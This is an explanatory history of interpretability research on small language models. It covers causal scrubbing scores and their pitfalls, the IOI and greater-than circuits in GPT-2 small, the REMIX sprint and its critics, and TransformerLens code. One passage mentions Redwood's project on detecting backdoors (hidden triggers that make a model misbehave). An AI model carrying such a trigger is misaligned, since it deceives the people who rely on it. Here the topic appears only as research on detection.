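The score falls because every added claim permits more swaps. The full hypothesis mixes up to 51 different inputs in a single pass, and 42 of them feed head 2.1. If the researchers slightly misdescribe what each position contains, at least one of those 42 inputs is likely to carry a false sign of imbalance, and the network then rejects a good string. Redwood's first description of this part recovered only 77%. The figure rose to 84% after the team accounted for head 0.0, which supplies the proportions and spreads its attention slightly less neatly than they had assumed.

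The 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22 for the scrubbed network, which is worse than constant guessing. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of about 0.57. One of Redwood's researchers raised this in a comment and apologized for leaving the comparison out. He argued that the result still meant something because the intact network is extremely confident, with a loss of 0.0003, so every error that a swap introduces adds a lot to the loss. Adjusting the scrubbed network's confidence should therefore bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. Another commenter answered that nobody else should care about worse-than-constant numbers without a much fuller justification.

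The dispute is over which baseline should score 0%. Shuffling the outputs of such a confident network produces a loss of 4.30, so a loss of 1.22 looks close to perfect by comparison. If the baseline were the constant guess, the same hypothesis would score roughly −110%.

### Induction heads in a two-layer model

Redwood also applied causal scrubbing to a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Two heads in its second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, are induction heads. Redwood tested the model on web text, at points where the latest token was one after which induction often helps. Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and Redwood scored each hypothesis by how much of this gap it closed. A score of zero therefore means that the model does as badly as it would without working induction heads,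 and these scores are not comparable with those for the parenthesis checker.

In the standard account, an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head to find the token to copy. Its queries and values should therefore depend only on the tokens, and its keys only on the previous-token head. Redwood scrubbed each of these three inputs separately and then all together, and loosened or tightened the hypothesis four times.

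| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include what all first-layer heads write about the current token (queries, values) or the previous one (keys) | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed in queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
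| Instead of leaving them unscrubbed, treat three of them, in the queries, as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first refinement helped most. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads evidently rely on this change. The second refinement takes into account that a longer match is better evidence of a repeat. If the text contains X, A, B and later X, A, then B is a better guess than if only A had recurred.

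The last two rows show a trade-off between accuracy and detail. Three first-layer heads attend mainly to the current token and to earlier copies of it. Leaving these and the previous-token head alone gave a score of 91% but left them unexplained. Since a first-layer head extracts the same information from any copy of a token, Redwood proposed that the three heads behave as if they attended only to the current token. This version scored 86%, but Redwood preferred it because it is more specific.

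Even for the refined hypothesis, the test established which routes carry information but not what the information is, because the nodes of I in these experiments had no readable labels. The 35% score did not surprise Redwood. When it asked some of the researchers who wrote the best-known paper on induction heads to guess the figure, their guesses were about right. The low score mostly quantified details that specialists already knew were missing from the simple explanation.

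### Scrubbing the IOI circuit

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later scrubbed its 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small in an informal test as part of his work at Redwood, and reported two results.

In the more permissive setting, he resampled every head outside the circuit and every connection between the circuit's heads that did not appear in the paper's diagram. He treated queries, keys, values and token positions separately. MLPs could pass information along any route in the circuit. The scrubbed model had an average logit difference of 1.85, 50% of the original. In the stricter setting, heads inside the circuit could influence one another only directly, except for a few routes through the first MLP to the places where the name movers read the names. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original.

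These percentages measure the logit difference kept, so zero means the model has no preference between the names. On the same scale, the circuit had scored 87% in the faithfulness test, which was gentler in two ways. It left every connection among the 26 heads intact, including those the explanation does not mention. It also replaced the other heads with averages, whereas scrubbing uses values that vary from one input to the next. Variengien's figures do not show how much each difference contributed. The drop from 50% to 22% suggests that much of the information travels through MLPs, which the IOI paper had left unexplained. The results also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the average in both settings.

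### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

A low score is good evidence that an explanation is incomplete, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is right. Redwood Research pointed out that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the dataset, and may barely distinguish between two that usually do. For the parenthesis checker, for example, the researchers first proposed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compare the counts, which recovered 88%. Adding the check for an opening parenthesis at the start raised the score to 93%, but the 88% score alone gave no sign that a check was missing.

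Redwood also worried about parts of a model that suppress a heuristic where it does not apply. The negative name movers might be such parts. On prompts where the heuristic works, they only lower performance, so a hypothesis that leaves them out can score too well. The gain from omitting them offsets losses elsewhere and hides that the explanation is incomplete.

A more specific hypothesis can also score higher for bad reasons. In one experiment on the parenthesis checker, the team split the information at each position into several terms and sampled each term from a different string. The score rose from 77% to 84%, although the more specific hypothesis should have been harder to satisfy. Mixing the terms had diluted signs of imbalance that the hypothesis left out. Redwood rejected the improvement and suggested adding an adversary, who could make any hypothesis more specific in whichever way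 changed the score most. For example, a hypothesis that allows the terms to come from different strings also allows them to come from the same string, and the adversary could require that.

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs whose workings they already knew. It correctly identified true hypotheses and measured how wrong some false ones were. But other false hypotheses recovered the full loss through cancellation, in which the scrubbed model does better on some inputs and worse on others by the same total amount. This tends to happen when the original model makes many mistakes.

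For example, suppose the three-digit network is faulty and B responds only when the second number is above 5. The network now gets 8% of inputs wrong, those in which the first number is 3 or less and the second is 4 or 5. A researcher who still believes that B's threshold is 3 will swap B's outputs among all inputs with a second number above 3. The scrubbed network is then right about nine times in ten on (1, 4, 7), where the real network is always wrong, and wrong about one time in ten on (8, 8, 8), where the real network is always right. Its overall error rate is still exactly 8%, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

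The method also cannot properly test some hypotheses. It allows swaps only between inputs with exactly equal feature values, which rules out most swaps if the feature is continuous. It also needs several inputs that share the feature, which may not exist if the feature is very specific. For example, probably only one text on the web has a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname right after each. Redwood acknowledged that it was inconsistent to be as strict as possible about which swaps to allow while being willing to accept hypotheses that scored well below 100%.

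### Redwood leaves interpretability

That willingness raised the question of how far below 100% an acceptable score could be. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the percentages. In late 2022 he had taken the low scores to mean that existing explanations were seriously incomplete, but he was now agnostic. He would have been inclined to think an explanation scoring 95% was basically correct, but at lower scores he could not tell whether an explanation was mostly right and missing minor factors or too wrong to be useful.

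He proposed that researchers use the scrubbing score to search for explanations, but judge those explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Similarly, developers already train language models to predict text, but judge them largely by the quality of what they write.

In a later review of the work, Shlegeris was no longer agnostic. He still thought loss recovered was by far the most reasonable measure of an explanation, and he doubted that anything simpler than the recursive algorithm could score a whole explanation with a single number. But he now saw the project's main contribution as its negative results, including what he called the "mediocre" ones for IOI. He was glad that these results had led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later. He believed that nobody had ever produced a highly faithful explanation of anything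 in a model larger than a toy, expected that nobody would, and wished that Redwood had never tried.

The scores were not the only reason for the change of mind, which Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), dated to about December 2022, while Redwood was running REMIX. During a week's break, Shlegeris asked himself whether the program made sense. One influence was Greenblatt's mostly unpublished work on "is" and "was" in models of two to four layers, where he found many small effects that he could not summarize without training another model. He concluded that a researcher who finds one real mechanism can easily mistake it for the whole explanation.

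The other influence was practical. Shlegeris and Greenblatt reviewed the problems that might require looking inside a model, and for most of them found an easier approach that did not require explaining the model in human terms. In a project on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), simple baselines beat the sophisticated methods they had built partly on ideas from causal scrubbing. In the first half of 2023, Redwood turned to settings where access to a model's internals might give an advantage over watching its behavior, whether or not anyone understood those internals.

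The decision is easier to defend on this account than on the review's. If nobody knew what a score of 50% meant, the scores alone were a weak reason to abandon a field. The failure to find uses for the explanations is a stronger reason, and it does not depend on how the scores are interpreted.

### Objections to the verdict

Another commenter under Redwood Research's post objected that people had used causal scrubbing successfully. The commenter had written a version of it to check a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock), and the explanation held up well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles set by Stephen Casper. These cases show that explanations can score well under the method, so its low scores elsewhere are not simply a product of the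 algorithm. But they all involve toy models, which Shlegeris had excluded from his claim.

When the post first appeared, Neel Nanda liked its central idea that an explanation consists of claims about which inputs are equivalent, but he worried that the method might set too high a bar for calling something a real circuit. Redwood's own results give his worry some support. By the stricter of Variengien's tests, the IOI circuit accounts for less than a quarter of the model's preference, yet the IOI team had used it to predict which prompts would make GPT-2 small answer wrongly. Predicting such prompts is an easy example of the further tasks that Shlegeris had proposed as a standard.

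The argument continued in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris. The skeptical case in its opening statements is that current work explains little of what models achieve and so is probably far from useful, though it is hard to be confident that a new field will fail.

### Causal abstraction

A commenter on Redwood's post said it closely resembled recent work at Stanford. A Redwood researcher replied that the problem was related but the algorithm was quite different. The Stanford work, which Atticus Geiger and others began publishing in 2020, uses the theory of causal abstraction. This theory describes when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one, and scientists have applied it to weather and brains as well as neural networks.

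Geiger's group and Redwood both replace an activation with its value on another input, but they treat the simple graph differently. For example, one can run the three-digit network on (5, 6, 7) and replace A's output with its output on (1, 9, 2) and B's with its output on (2, 0, 5). Under causal abstraction, one makes the same replacements in the simple graph, where both checks now fail and the answer becomes "no". The network should then change its answer to "no" as well. Causal scrubbing never changes any value in the simple graph. It would use these two outputs together only when the reference input already had the label "no", and the loss should stay the same.

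The usual score in Geiger's approach is the share of replacements after which the network and the simple graph give the same answer. Because this compares them input by input, errors cannot cancel out. With the faulty B, it would count every disagreement on inputs such as (1, 4, 7). Causal scrubbing gives each route through the model its own input, so it can create mixtures that replacements in the ordinary graph cannot, and can catch some errors that Geiger's method misses. Each method accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects. The computing time for causal scrubbing can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, while the time for a single run of Geiger's method grows only in proportion to it.

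In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out to give the field a common language, in which causal scrubbing is a form of ablation and path patching is a chain of replacements that build on one another. They also extended the theory to features spread over many neurons, which earlier versions could not isolate. Redwood had handled such features by rewriting G, the model's computational graph, to split a component's output into the proposed feature and a remainder, which it treated as irrelevant. The team used this method to test whether head 0.0 of the parenthesis checker writes a proportion along a single direction.

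### How widely researchers use it now

Few researchers took up causal scrubbing. Shlegeris gave three reasons in his review: it is fairly annoying to implement, it makes people's explanations look bad, and the field puts little effort into checking whether explanations are faithful. Redwood's own software did not help adoption, and Shlegeris at first advised people to write their own version, which one reader did over a weekend. Redwood later released its code, along with the teaching material from REMIX.

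There are some signs that causal scrubbing has stayed in use. An undated page from a collection of interpretability tests, *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, lists a causal scrubbing script alongside one for replacing single activations, which it demonstrates on IOI. The method has probably had more influence through ACDC, an algorithm that searches a model for circuits automatically. One of ACDC's authors said causal scrubbing inspired it. ACDC goes through a model's connections and keeps those that matter for a task, without needing a starting hypothesis. The researcher has to supply any labels for the parts afterwards.

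## The call for model behaviors and the REMIX research sprint

In October 2022 Redwood did not yet know whether the circuit for choosing between names was typical. To find out, it needed more people studying more behaviors. In mid-October it asked the public to suggest model behaviors, and on 27 October it advertised for people to join the REMIX research sprint.

### What made a behavior worth studying

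Redwood Research wanted a task that appears in language models' training text, with a simple rule that gives the answer and that GPT-2 small follows.

Acronyms were a good example. After "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (", GPT-2 small continues with "BGA". A programmer can find such cases in a large body of text with a regular expression, which is a search pattern, and can write the rule as a short Python function that takes the first letter of each capitalized word and then closes the bracket. The rule does not have to hold every time, since some real acronyms skip a word. By this standard Redwood's own name task was a weaker example, because it is hard to write a pattern that finds all such sentences.

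Redwood listed other tasks that it or its friends had already found:

- Email addresses: if a man introduces himself as John Smith of Apple, the model gives his address as johnsmith@apple.com.
- Citation numbers: if the first claim in a passage ends with "[1]", the model puts "[2]" after the next one.
- Verb agreement: after "The keys to the cabinet" the model prefers "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular.
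- File names: once a web page has shown a picture of a man in a hat with a matching file name, the model gives a picture of "A dog in my house" the name dog_in_house.jpg.

Redwood was less keen on closing brackets and on slight variations of known tasks. To count as a success, the model's output only had to correlate with the answer the rule gives, and the right answer did not have to rank first.

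Because of the third condition, almost all the candidate projects were things GPT-2 small could do, so the choice of model was settled before anyone had chosen a project. Redwood called GPT-2 small "frankly not that good at most things" and was only moderately interested in tasks that needed a bigger model. It built a web app where volunteers could try prompts on GPT-2 small, and it pointed them to a bounty that Neel Nanda was offering for much the same thing. The first condition was harder to check, because OpenAI never released the web text it trained GPT-2 on and volunteers had to use a public imitation.

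Readers sent in behaviors they had found. One noticed that after "Either you go to the cinema," the model gives "or" a probability of about 40% to 60%. Another tried converting miles to kilometers and got the right format with the wrong numbers. A third found that after "from 1874 to" the model tends to predict a later year, and that it does the same with dates and times of day. The Redwood researcher who answered the comments loved this example, and replied that GPT-2 small seemed bad at adding numbers but had clearly learned their rough order. The best-documented project of the sprint that followed was about this ability.

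### The design of the sprint

REMIX applicants needed some Python and linear algebra but no interpretability experience. Redwood Research offered to pay participants for their time and cover their travel and housing, and it asked them to stay for at least a month.

The first week was a course with pair programming, modeled on MLAB, Redwood's machine learning bootcamp. On Monday participants would learn to extract the outputs of attention heads and intervene on them. On Tuesday they would reproduce known results on induction heads in a small language model, and on Wednesday they would test those results with causal scrubbing. They would work on the parenthesis checker on Thursday and part of the IOI work on Friday. After that they would split into small groups and divide their time between their own investigations and reading and criticizing each other's findings. They did not have to bring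 research plans, since Redwood's staff would direct the research by default. Volunteers for team leader would arrive early and stay for about two months.

Participants used Redwood's own library for rewriting a model's computational graph and running interventions on it. Redwood thought many of its experiments would be painful and error-prone with other tools. REMIX therefore taught participants to work with GPT-2 small, which Nanda's library was also making popular, but not with that library.

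Redwood had held back from a project of this size because the field had no clear standard of evidence. If each group defended its explanation with experiments of its own design, someone experienced would have to review them all, and Redwood expected a lot of unreliable work. Causal scrubbing seemed to solve this because it derives the tests from the explanation itself. Redwood planned to require it for all serious research submitted for internal review, while letting participants explore with any methods they liked.

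Redwood acknowledged that the algorithm can reject an explanation but never confirm one, yet still expected reviews to go much faster. That depended on reviewers knowing how to interpret a middling score, and within months Shlegeris said he did not. The sprint both applied the standard and served as an early test of it.

Redwood expected most participants to work on a single model, with perhaps a few on somewhat larger ones. It also considered a wiki of observations about the parts of models, like OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of images showing what the units of vision networks respond to. A shared model makes such a wiki much more useful, since a note about head 9.6 of GPT-2 small doesn't help someone studying a different network.

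### The greater-than circuit

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu did the work as REMIX participants, and Alexandre Variengien of the IOI team supervised it.

The team generated the sentences from one template, with 120 nouns for things that last a while and start years from the twelfth to the eighteenth century. The model's tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps common years such as 1700 whole, so the token "00" never follows "17" in ordinary text. The team therefore left out years that form a single token. They also left out the first and last remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer.

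Many answers are right here, so a logit difference between two tokens would not do. If YY is the start year's last two digits and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit answer y, the main measure was

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY).

A model that gave 90% of its probability to the years after 32 and 8% to the rest would score 82%. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. But a model that always answered "99" would score 100%, so the team added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1). GPT-2 small averaged 6.0% on this measure. Its probabilities fall off for years more than 15 or 20 after the start, probably because it has learned how long wars and pilgrimages usually last.

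#### Finding the parts

The team used path patching, as the IOI team had. They made an uninformative version of each prompt by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally raises the score of every year after 32 will then raise the score of every year after 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 32, so the probability difference falls.

They first used patching to measure the direct effect of each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs on the output. The last four MLPs, 8 to 11, mattered most, along with head 9.1. An MLP cannot read the start year from an earlier token, so attention heads had to supply the "32". Patching into the MLPs showed that MLP 9 relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relied on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. These seven heads and four MLPs completed the circuit, apart from a further step back to the input tokens that the team took separately.

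The heads attend from the last position to the start year's final two digits, "32", and their output raises the score of those digits above that of every other token. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also the main induction heads of the IOI circuit. The prompt suits induction heads because "17" appeared earlier, followed by "32".

The MLPs then turn "32" into a preference for later years. To see how, the team multiplied each MLP's output by the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores. They also measured how far performance fell when they patched each MLP's direct effect on the output, and when they patched its effect through later MLPs.

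| MLP | Fall from patching its direct effect | Fall from patching its effect through later MLPs | Years whose scores its output changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | Mainly the start year itself |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | Raises the years after the start year |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | Raises the years after the start year |
| 11 | Not given | None come after it | Raises roughly the next 50 years |

#### Testing the circuit

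In the main test, the team ran the whole model on the 01 prompts and supplied the real start year only along the circuit's paths. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the intact model's, and cutoff sharpness rose slightly, to 8%. When they instead gave the circuit the 01 prompts and everything else the real prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to years that had already passed than to later ones.

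This test is harder than the faithfulness test of the IOI circuit, which left the MLPs intact, because here the MLPs received the wrong year from every component outside the circuit. But like the IOI test, it assesses which connections matter, not what they carry. The claim that heads copy the year and MLPs compare it rests on separate analyses of their outputs. The result was solid enough that researchers later used the circuit as a known answer to test automatic methods for finding circuits.

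#### Inside the MLPs

The IOI team had left the MLPs unexplained, and Hanna and his colleagues made more progress on them, though their explanation was incomplete. They patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 separately, and most had almost no effect on the task. None of the important neurons could compute "greater than" alone, because each raises and lowers a fixed pattern of tokens, and its activation only makes that pattern stronger or weaker. The correct pattern depends on the start year, beginning at 33 after 1732 and at 61 after 1760. A sum of many neurons can produce these different patterns because different neurons fire for different start years. The ten most important neurons together gave a rough version of the right pattern, and adding more sharpened it.

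The team also looked at how the MLPs receive the year. When they reduced the input of MLP 8 to two dimensions, the start years lay in order around a curve, which looks like a number line that the MLPs could read. But removing those dimensions hardly affected the model, and erasing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output only reduced the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%. There is therefore little evidence that the model depends on this ordering.

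#### Where the circuit works and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues then tried other sentences that call for a larger number. They left only the connections in the original circuit in place and measured how much of its performance the model kept. It kept 98.8% on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a price range for a luxury good. On a bare list of rising years it kept only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

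The model also uses the circuit where it should not. Given an event that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it predicts a later year, and it does the same with years BC, which count down. It also fails to use the circuit on "17YY is smaller than 17", where it repeats YY and relies on different heads and MLPs.

The paper placed the mechanism somewhere between memorization and arithmetic. The MLPs might contain something like a lookup table that stores the later years for each start year. If so, the interesting part is how the model recognizes when to use the table, which it does across varied sentences and sometimes wrongly. Its failures on "smaller than" suggest that it lacks a general grasp of number, but it reuses the mechanism across wars, prices and lists, which is evidence against rote recall of particular phrases.

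### Other work from the sprint

A second REMIX project contributed to ACDC, a method for finding circuits automatically. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) thanks Redwood in its acknowledgements for support through REMIX and credits Oliver Hayman with work on an earlier prototype during the sprint.

Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain studied memorization in GPT-2 small. Their project is known mainly because Nanda, who was advising several REMIX teams from outside, recorded one of his conversations with them. He published it as *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, an experiment to see whether other people could learn from feedback on someone else's project.

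The number of other projects is hard to establish because Redwood left much of its research from this period unpublished. The two best-documented results have little to do with the plan for dozens of people to accumulate explanations under one standard. One is a careful analysis of a single circuit, supervised by a researcher from the IOI project, and the other is a tool that reduces the need for manual search.

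### The streetlight objection

Redwood's second condition, that a simple rule should give the answer, favors behaviors that are easy to explain. Shlegeris raised this objection himself in the REMIX announcement. He suspected that models mostly rely on "huge piles of correlations and heuristics", and thought it was unclear how to say what an explanation should achieve in those cases.

His evidence was the work on "is" and "was", and Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt later described how it differed from the usual project. Greenblatt studied how a small model chooses between these two words because that choice accounts for a fairly large part of its prediction error, without knowing whether the model followed any neat rule. He rewrote the model as a sum. The first-order terms gave the effect of each earlier word on its own, the second-order terms gave corrections that depend on two words together,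 and so on. He read a great deal of web text to see what the terms were responding to. He found heuristics layered on other heuristics, such as extra attention to capitalized words, and terms that subtracted part of an earlier effect. The higher-order terms also required a great deal of computation.

This led Greenblatt to a broader complaint, that researchers choose an easy behavior and then look for parts of the model that are easy to read, often without checking what fraction of the behavior those parts explain. The first half of the complaint applies to the greater-than project, whose researchers wrote a template specifically to elicit an ability that GPT-2 small has. The second half mostly does not, because they measured how much of the behavior the circuit preserved and the figure was high. Even so, the comparison involves four MLPs and many neurons, which is closer to Greenblatt's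 picture than to the three-step rule for names.

The "is" and "was" result has limits too. Some of Greenblatt's small models had an unusual design that made the sums easier to write down. He thinks larger models are mostly no easier, but acknowledged that his results might not fully carry over.

Shlegeris wanted to go ahead anyway. He accepted that the program addressed a part of the problem he already believed people could solve, and that finding better strategies for the hard part might be the best research of all. But Redwood was working on those too, and he was still learning something from each new streetlight example, although he could imagine learning less from each after ten more. Earlier examples had also been useful in unplanned ways. The IOI work had found heads that pass on pointers, and trying to explain behaviors had led Redwood to causal scrubbing.

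He guessed that the research would be worth the program's financial cost, and probably the organizers' time too. But he did not base the decision on that guess, because he thought it was strange to expect a large group to make progress this way. Redwood also wanted to train people, find some to hire, and practice running a large joint project in case AI safety ever needed a huge one. The streetlight objection does not undermine those reasons, but judged by them, the sprint was a success only if it trained people well.

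### Critics and Redwood's answer

In the spring of 2023, a group of anonymous critics who had talked to people in and around Redwood wrote that it had scaled up its interpretability projects too fast. They said it had brought in 30 to 50 junior people for REMIX, and that many of the projects had predictably failed for lack of proper mentoring. They also said Redwood did not plan to pursue the agenda for more than another six months, which made them doubt that the program was justified even on optimistic assumptions. They later estimated that at least a quarter of Redwood's spending had gone into scaling up projects, including REMIX, before it had a research agenda it was confident in.

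Some of this criticism is hard to check. The claim about mentoring relied on private conversations, and the figure of 30 to 50 may not be a count of the people who came, since Redwood had announced that it expected to accept that many. There was also testimony in Redwood's favor that ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, had found more of its staff through Redwood's training programs and applicant pool than through any other single source. The total at the time was three employees and two people on work trials, who came through several routes, including REMIX.

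Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, conceded that growing too quickly was the most important error Redwood had made, and he traced it partly to not having a clear idea of what kind of research output it was aiming for. Two people had warned him about this several times. He had worried that waiting for an unrealistic degree of clarity would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong. He was writing about Redwood as a whole and did not mention REMIX or its mentoring. He disagreed with the critics about what Redwood had achieved, and rated causal scrubbing substantially more important than the IOI paper, which they had singled out for praise.

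Redwood's own staff have since lent support to the critics' point about the agenda. Greenblatt recalled that he and Shlegeris had already become much more pessimistic about interpretability before REMIX began. They had come to feel that the published literature implied a firmer understanding than anyone had, and that their own work was not going much beyond it. The participants therefore arrived to scale up a method that at least two of the people behind it seriously doubted, and Shlegeris's doubts grew during the program.

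Shlegeris has since said that Redwood could have worked like biologists with the first microscope, asking simple questions about neural networks, measuring the answers in the most straightforward way and reporting whatever they saw. Greenblatt was not sure he had a strong view, but thought that "not do interpretability" was a pretty reasonable alternative. Shlegeris agreed, and said he would rather have spent the time working out what a plan for AI safety required.

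## TransformerLens, its tutorials and the public lists of open problems

Redwood used its own software for causal scrubbing and REMIX, but Nanda's library, TransformerLens, became more widely used. The IOI team had used and extended it before it was renamed. Most of its tutorials used GPT-2 small. Nanda also published a long list of open problems.

### How the library works

When Nanda began independent research, there was plenty of free software for training and running language models but little for examining their internals. At Anthropic he had seen how much a good tool, Garcon, could speed up research, and he took the core features of TransformerLens from it. He wanted researchers to see the result of an experiment almost as soon as they thought of it.

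A model's weights are easy to read because they are stored in a file. Its activations, the numbers it computes on a particular input, are harder to get at because ordinary code discards them after use. TransformerLens therefore loads published weights into its own version of the transformer, the HookedTransformer, which has a named hook point at every notable activation. A hook point does nothing until a researcher attaches a function to it. The function then receives the activation whenever the model computes it, and can record it or return a changed one for the model to use instead.

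The names follow a regular scheme:

- `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` holds the attention weights of all twelve heads in layer 0.
- `blocks.0.attn.hook_v` holds their values, the information each head can copy from each position.
- `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` holds the residual stream after layer 6.

TransformerLens is built on PyTorch, which has its own hooks, but those attach to whole layers. Each TransformerLens hook point attaches to a single activation, so a researcher can edit one step inside a layer without knowing how the code is organized.

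`run_with_cache` runs the model and returns its logits and a dictionary of the intermediate activations. For a 33-token sentence, the attention pattern for layer 0 is a 12 × 33 × 33 array, with one grid per head. Storing every activation takes a lot of memory for large models or many prompts, so researchers can choose which activations to keep and stop the run after the layer that produces them.

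### Removing one head

These lines, condensed from the main demo notebook, load GPT-2 small and ablate one head:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
tokens = model.to_tokens(text)

def remove_head(v, hook):
    v[:, :, 8, :] = 0.0
    return v

before = model(tokens, return_type="loss")
after = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens,
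    return_type="loss",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_v", remove_head)],
)
```

The array `v` has four dimensions: the prompt, the position in the prompt, the head, and the 64 numbers that make up each value. The line inside `remove_head` sets the values of head 0.8 to zero at every position. A head's output is a weighted mixture of its values, so head 0.8 now contributes nothing that depends on the text. `run_with_hooks` attaches the function for this run and removes it afterwards. If the function crashes halfway, the hook can stay in place and silently alter later runs. Nanda advises users who see strange results to reset all hooks.

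In the TransformerLens demo, this ablation raises the loss by about 1.45, so the probability the model typically gives the correct next token falls to less than a quarter of its former value. (Nanda's commentary refers to head 7, but the code ablates head 8.) The experiment takes seconds, but a result from one sentence is weak evidence about what the head does.

The notebook then turns to IOI. Nanda takes two prompts that differ only in whether Mary or John gives the milk. He caches the activations from the first, where the answer is "John". Then he runs the second prompt repeatedly, each time replacing the residual stream at one layer and one position with the cached version. He scores each run by

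(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where every term is the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary", "clean" refers to the first prompt and "corrupted" to the second. A score of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and a score of 1 that it fully restored the first prompt's answer.

With 12 layers and 17 positions, this takes 204 runs. In the early layers, only the second mention of the giver's name matters. The information stays at that position until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token. The four S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit are in these two layers. A beginner can locate an important step of the circuit with one pair of prompts and a short loop, though finding the individual heads takes more work.

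### What the library does to the weights

TransformerLens also rewrites a model's weights as it loads them, to make them easier to interpret. The reference page for its main class, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, covers four changes that are on by default. None of them alters the model's predictions.

- **Folding in layer norm.** Before a component reads the residual stream, a layer norm subtracts the stream's mean, rescales it to a standard size, multiplies it by learned weights w and adds a learned bias b. The component then applies its own matrix W. Since w and b are fixed after training, the library multiplies them into W and the component's bias in advance, leaving only the subtraction and rescaling as a separate step.
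- **Centering the weights that write to the stream.** Every layer norm subtracts the mean, so adding the same constant to all 768 numbers in the stream has no effect. The library removes this useless part.
- **Centering the unembedding**, the final matrix that turns the stream into logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the library shifts the logits to an average of zero.
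- **Folding value biases.** Each head adds a constant to its output regardless of the input. The library moves these constants into one bias for the whole layer.

The third change alters the model's logits but not the difference between any two of them, so it does not affect the IOI measure.

Users who accept the defaults can check one another's work closely. In the main demo, when John gives the milk, the logit for "Mary" is 2.738 higher than the logit for "John". In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, Nanda uses the same prompt with one more transformation of the weights switched on and gets logits of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John", a difference of 2.74.

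Although the processed weights preserve the model's predictions, some interventions can give different results on them. Setting a head's values to zero removes its constant contribution on the original weights but not on the processed ones, where that constant is part of the layer's shared bias. The code above can therefore report a different loss depending on how the user loaded the model.

Another default does affect predictions somewhat. The library adds a special token to the start of any text the user enters. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to expect one, but many heads attend to the first position when nothing else is relevant, and they tend to lose information about whatever word is there. Nanda found that the extra token often made the model's behavior more stable.

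### GPT-2 small in the tutorials

The quick start on TransformerLens's front page and the main demo both load GPT-2, although the library could already load more than 40 models when Nanda wrote the demo. The exploratory demo retraces the IOI analysis on GPT-2 small, giving up some rigor for speed.

Nanda begins that demo by thinking about what a transformer could do. Counting names from the final "to" is hard, because a head that puts 0.3 of its attention on each of two Johns gets much the same result as one that puts 0.6 on a single John. Checking at the second "John" whether the name has occurred before is much easier. That suggests one head to detect the repeat and another to move that information to the end, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues found.

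He then tests the model on eight prompts, in four pairs that swap the two people's roles. The pairing matters because a bias in the final layer norm favors "John" over "Mary" by about 1 regardless of the sentence. The logit difference averages 3.552, close to the IOI team's 3.56, though the match is partly luck, since the eight values range from 1.72 to 5.77.

StefanHex's tutorial from the winter of 2022–23, meant to teach the basic methods in a weekend, also loads GPT-2 first. Its example is an induction task in which the model should predict "Hart" after "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex". Replacing the residual stream at different layers showed that GPT-2 spread the computation over many layers. StefanHex attributed this to the model being much bigger than the task requires, or perhaps to dropout, and switched to a two-layer model in which each step happened in one place. So GPT-2 small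 was the usual starting point even where a smaller model was better for teaching.

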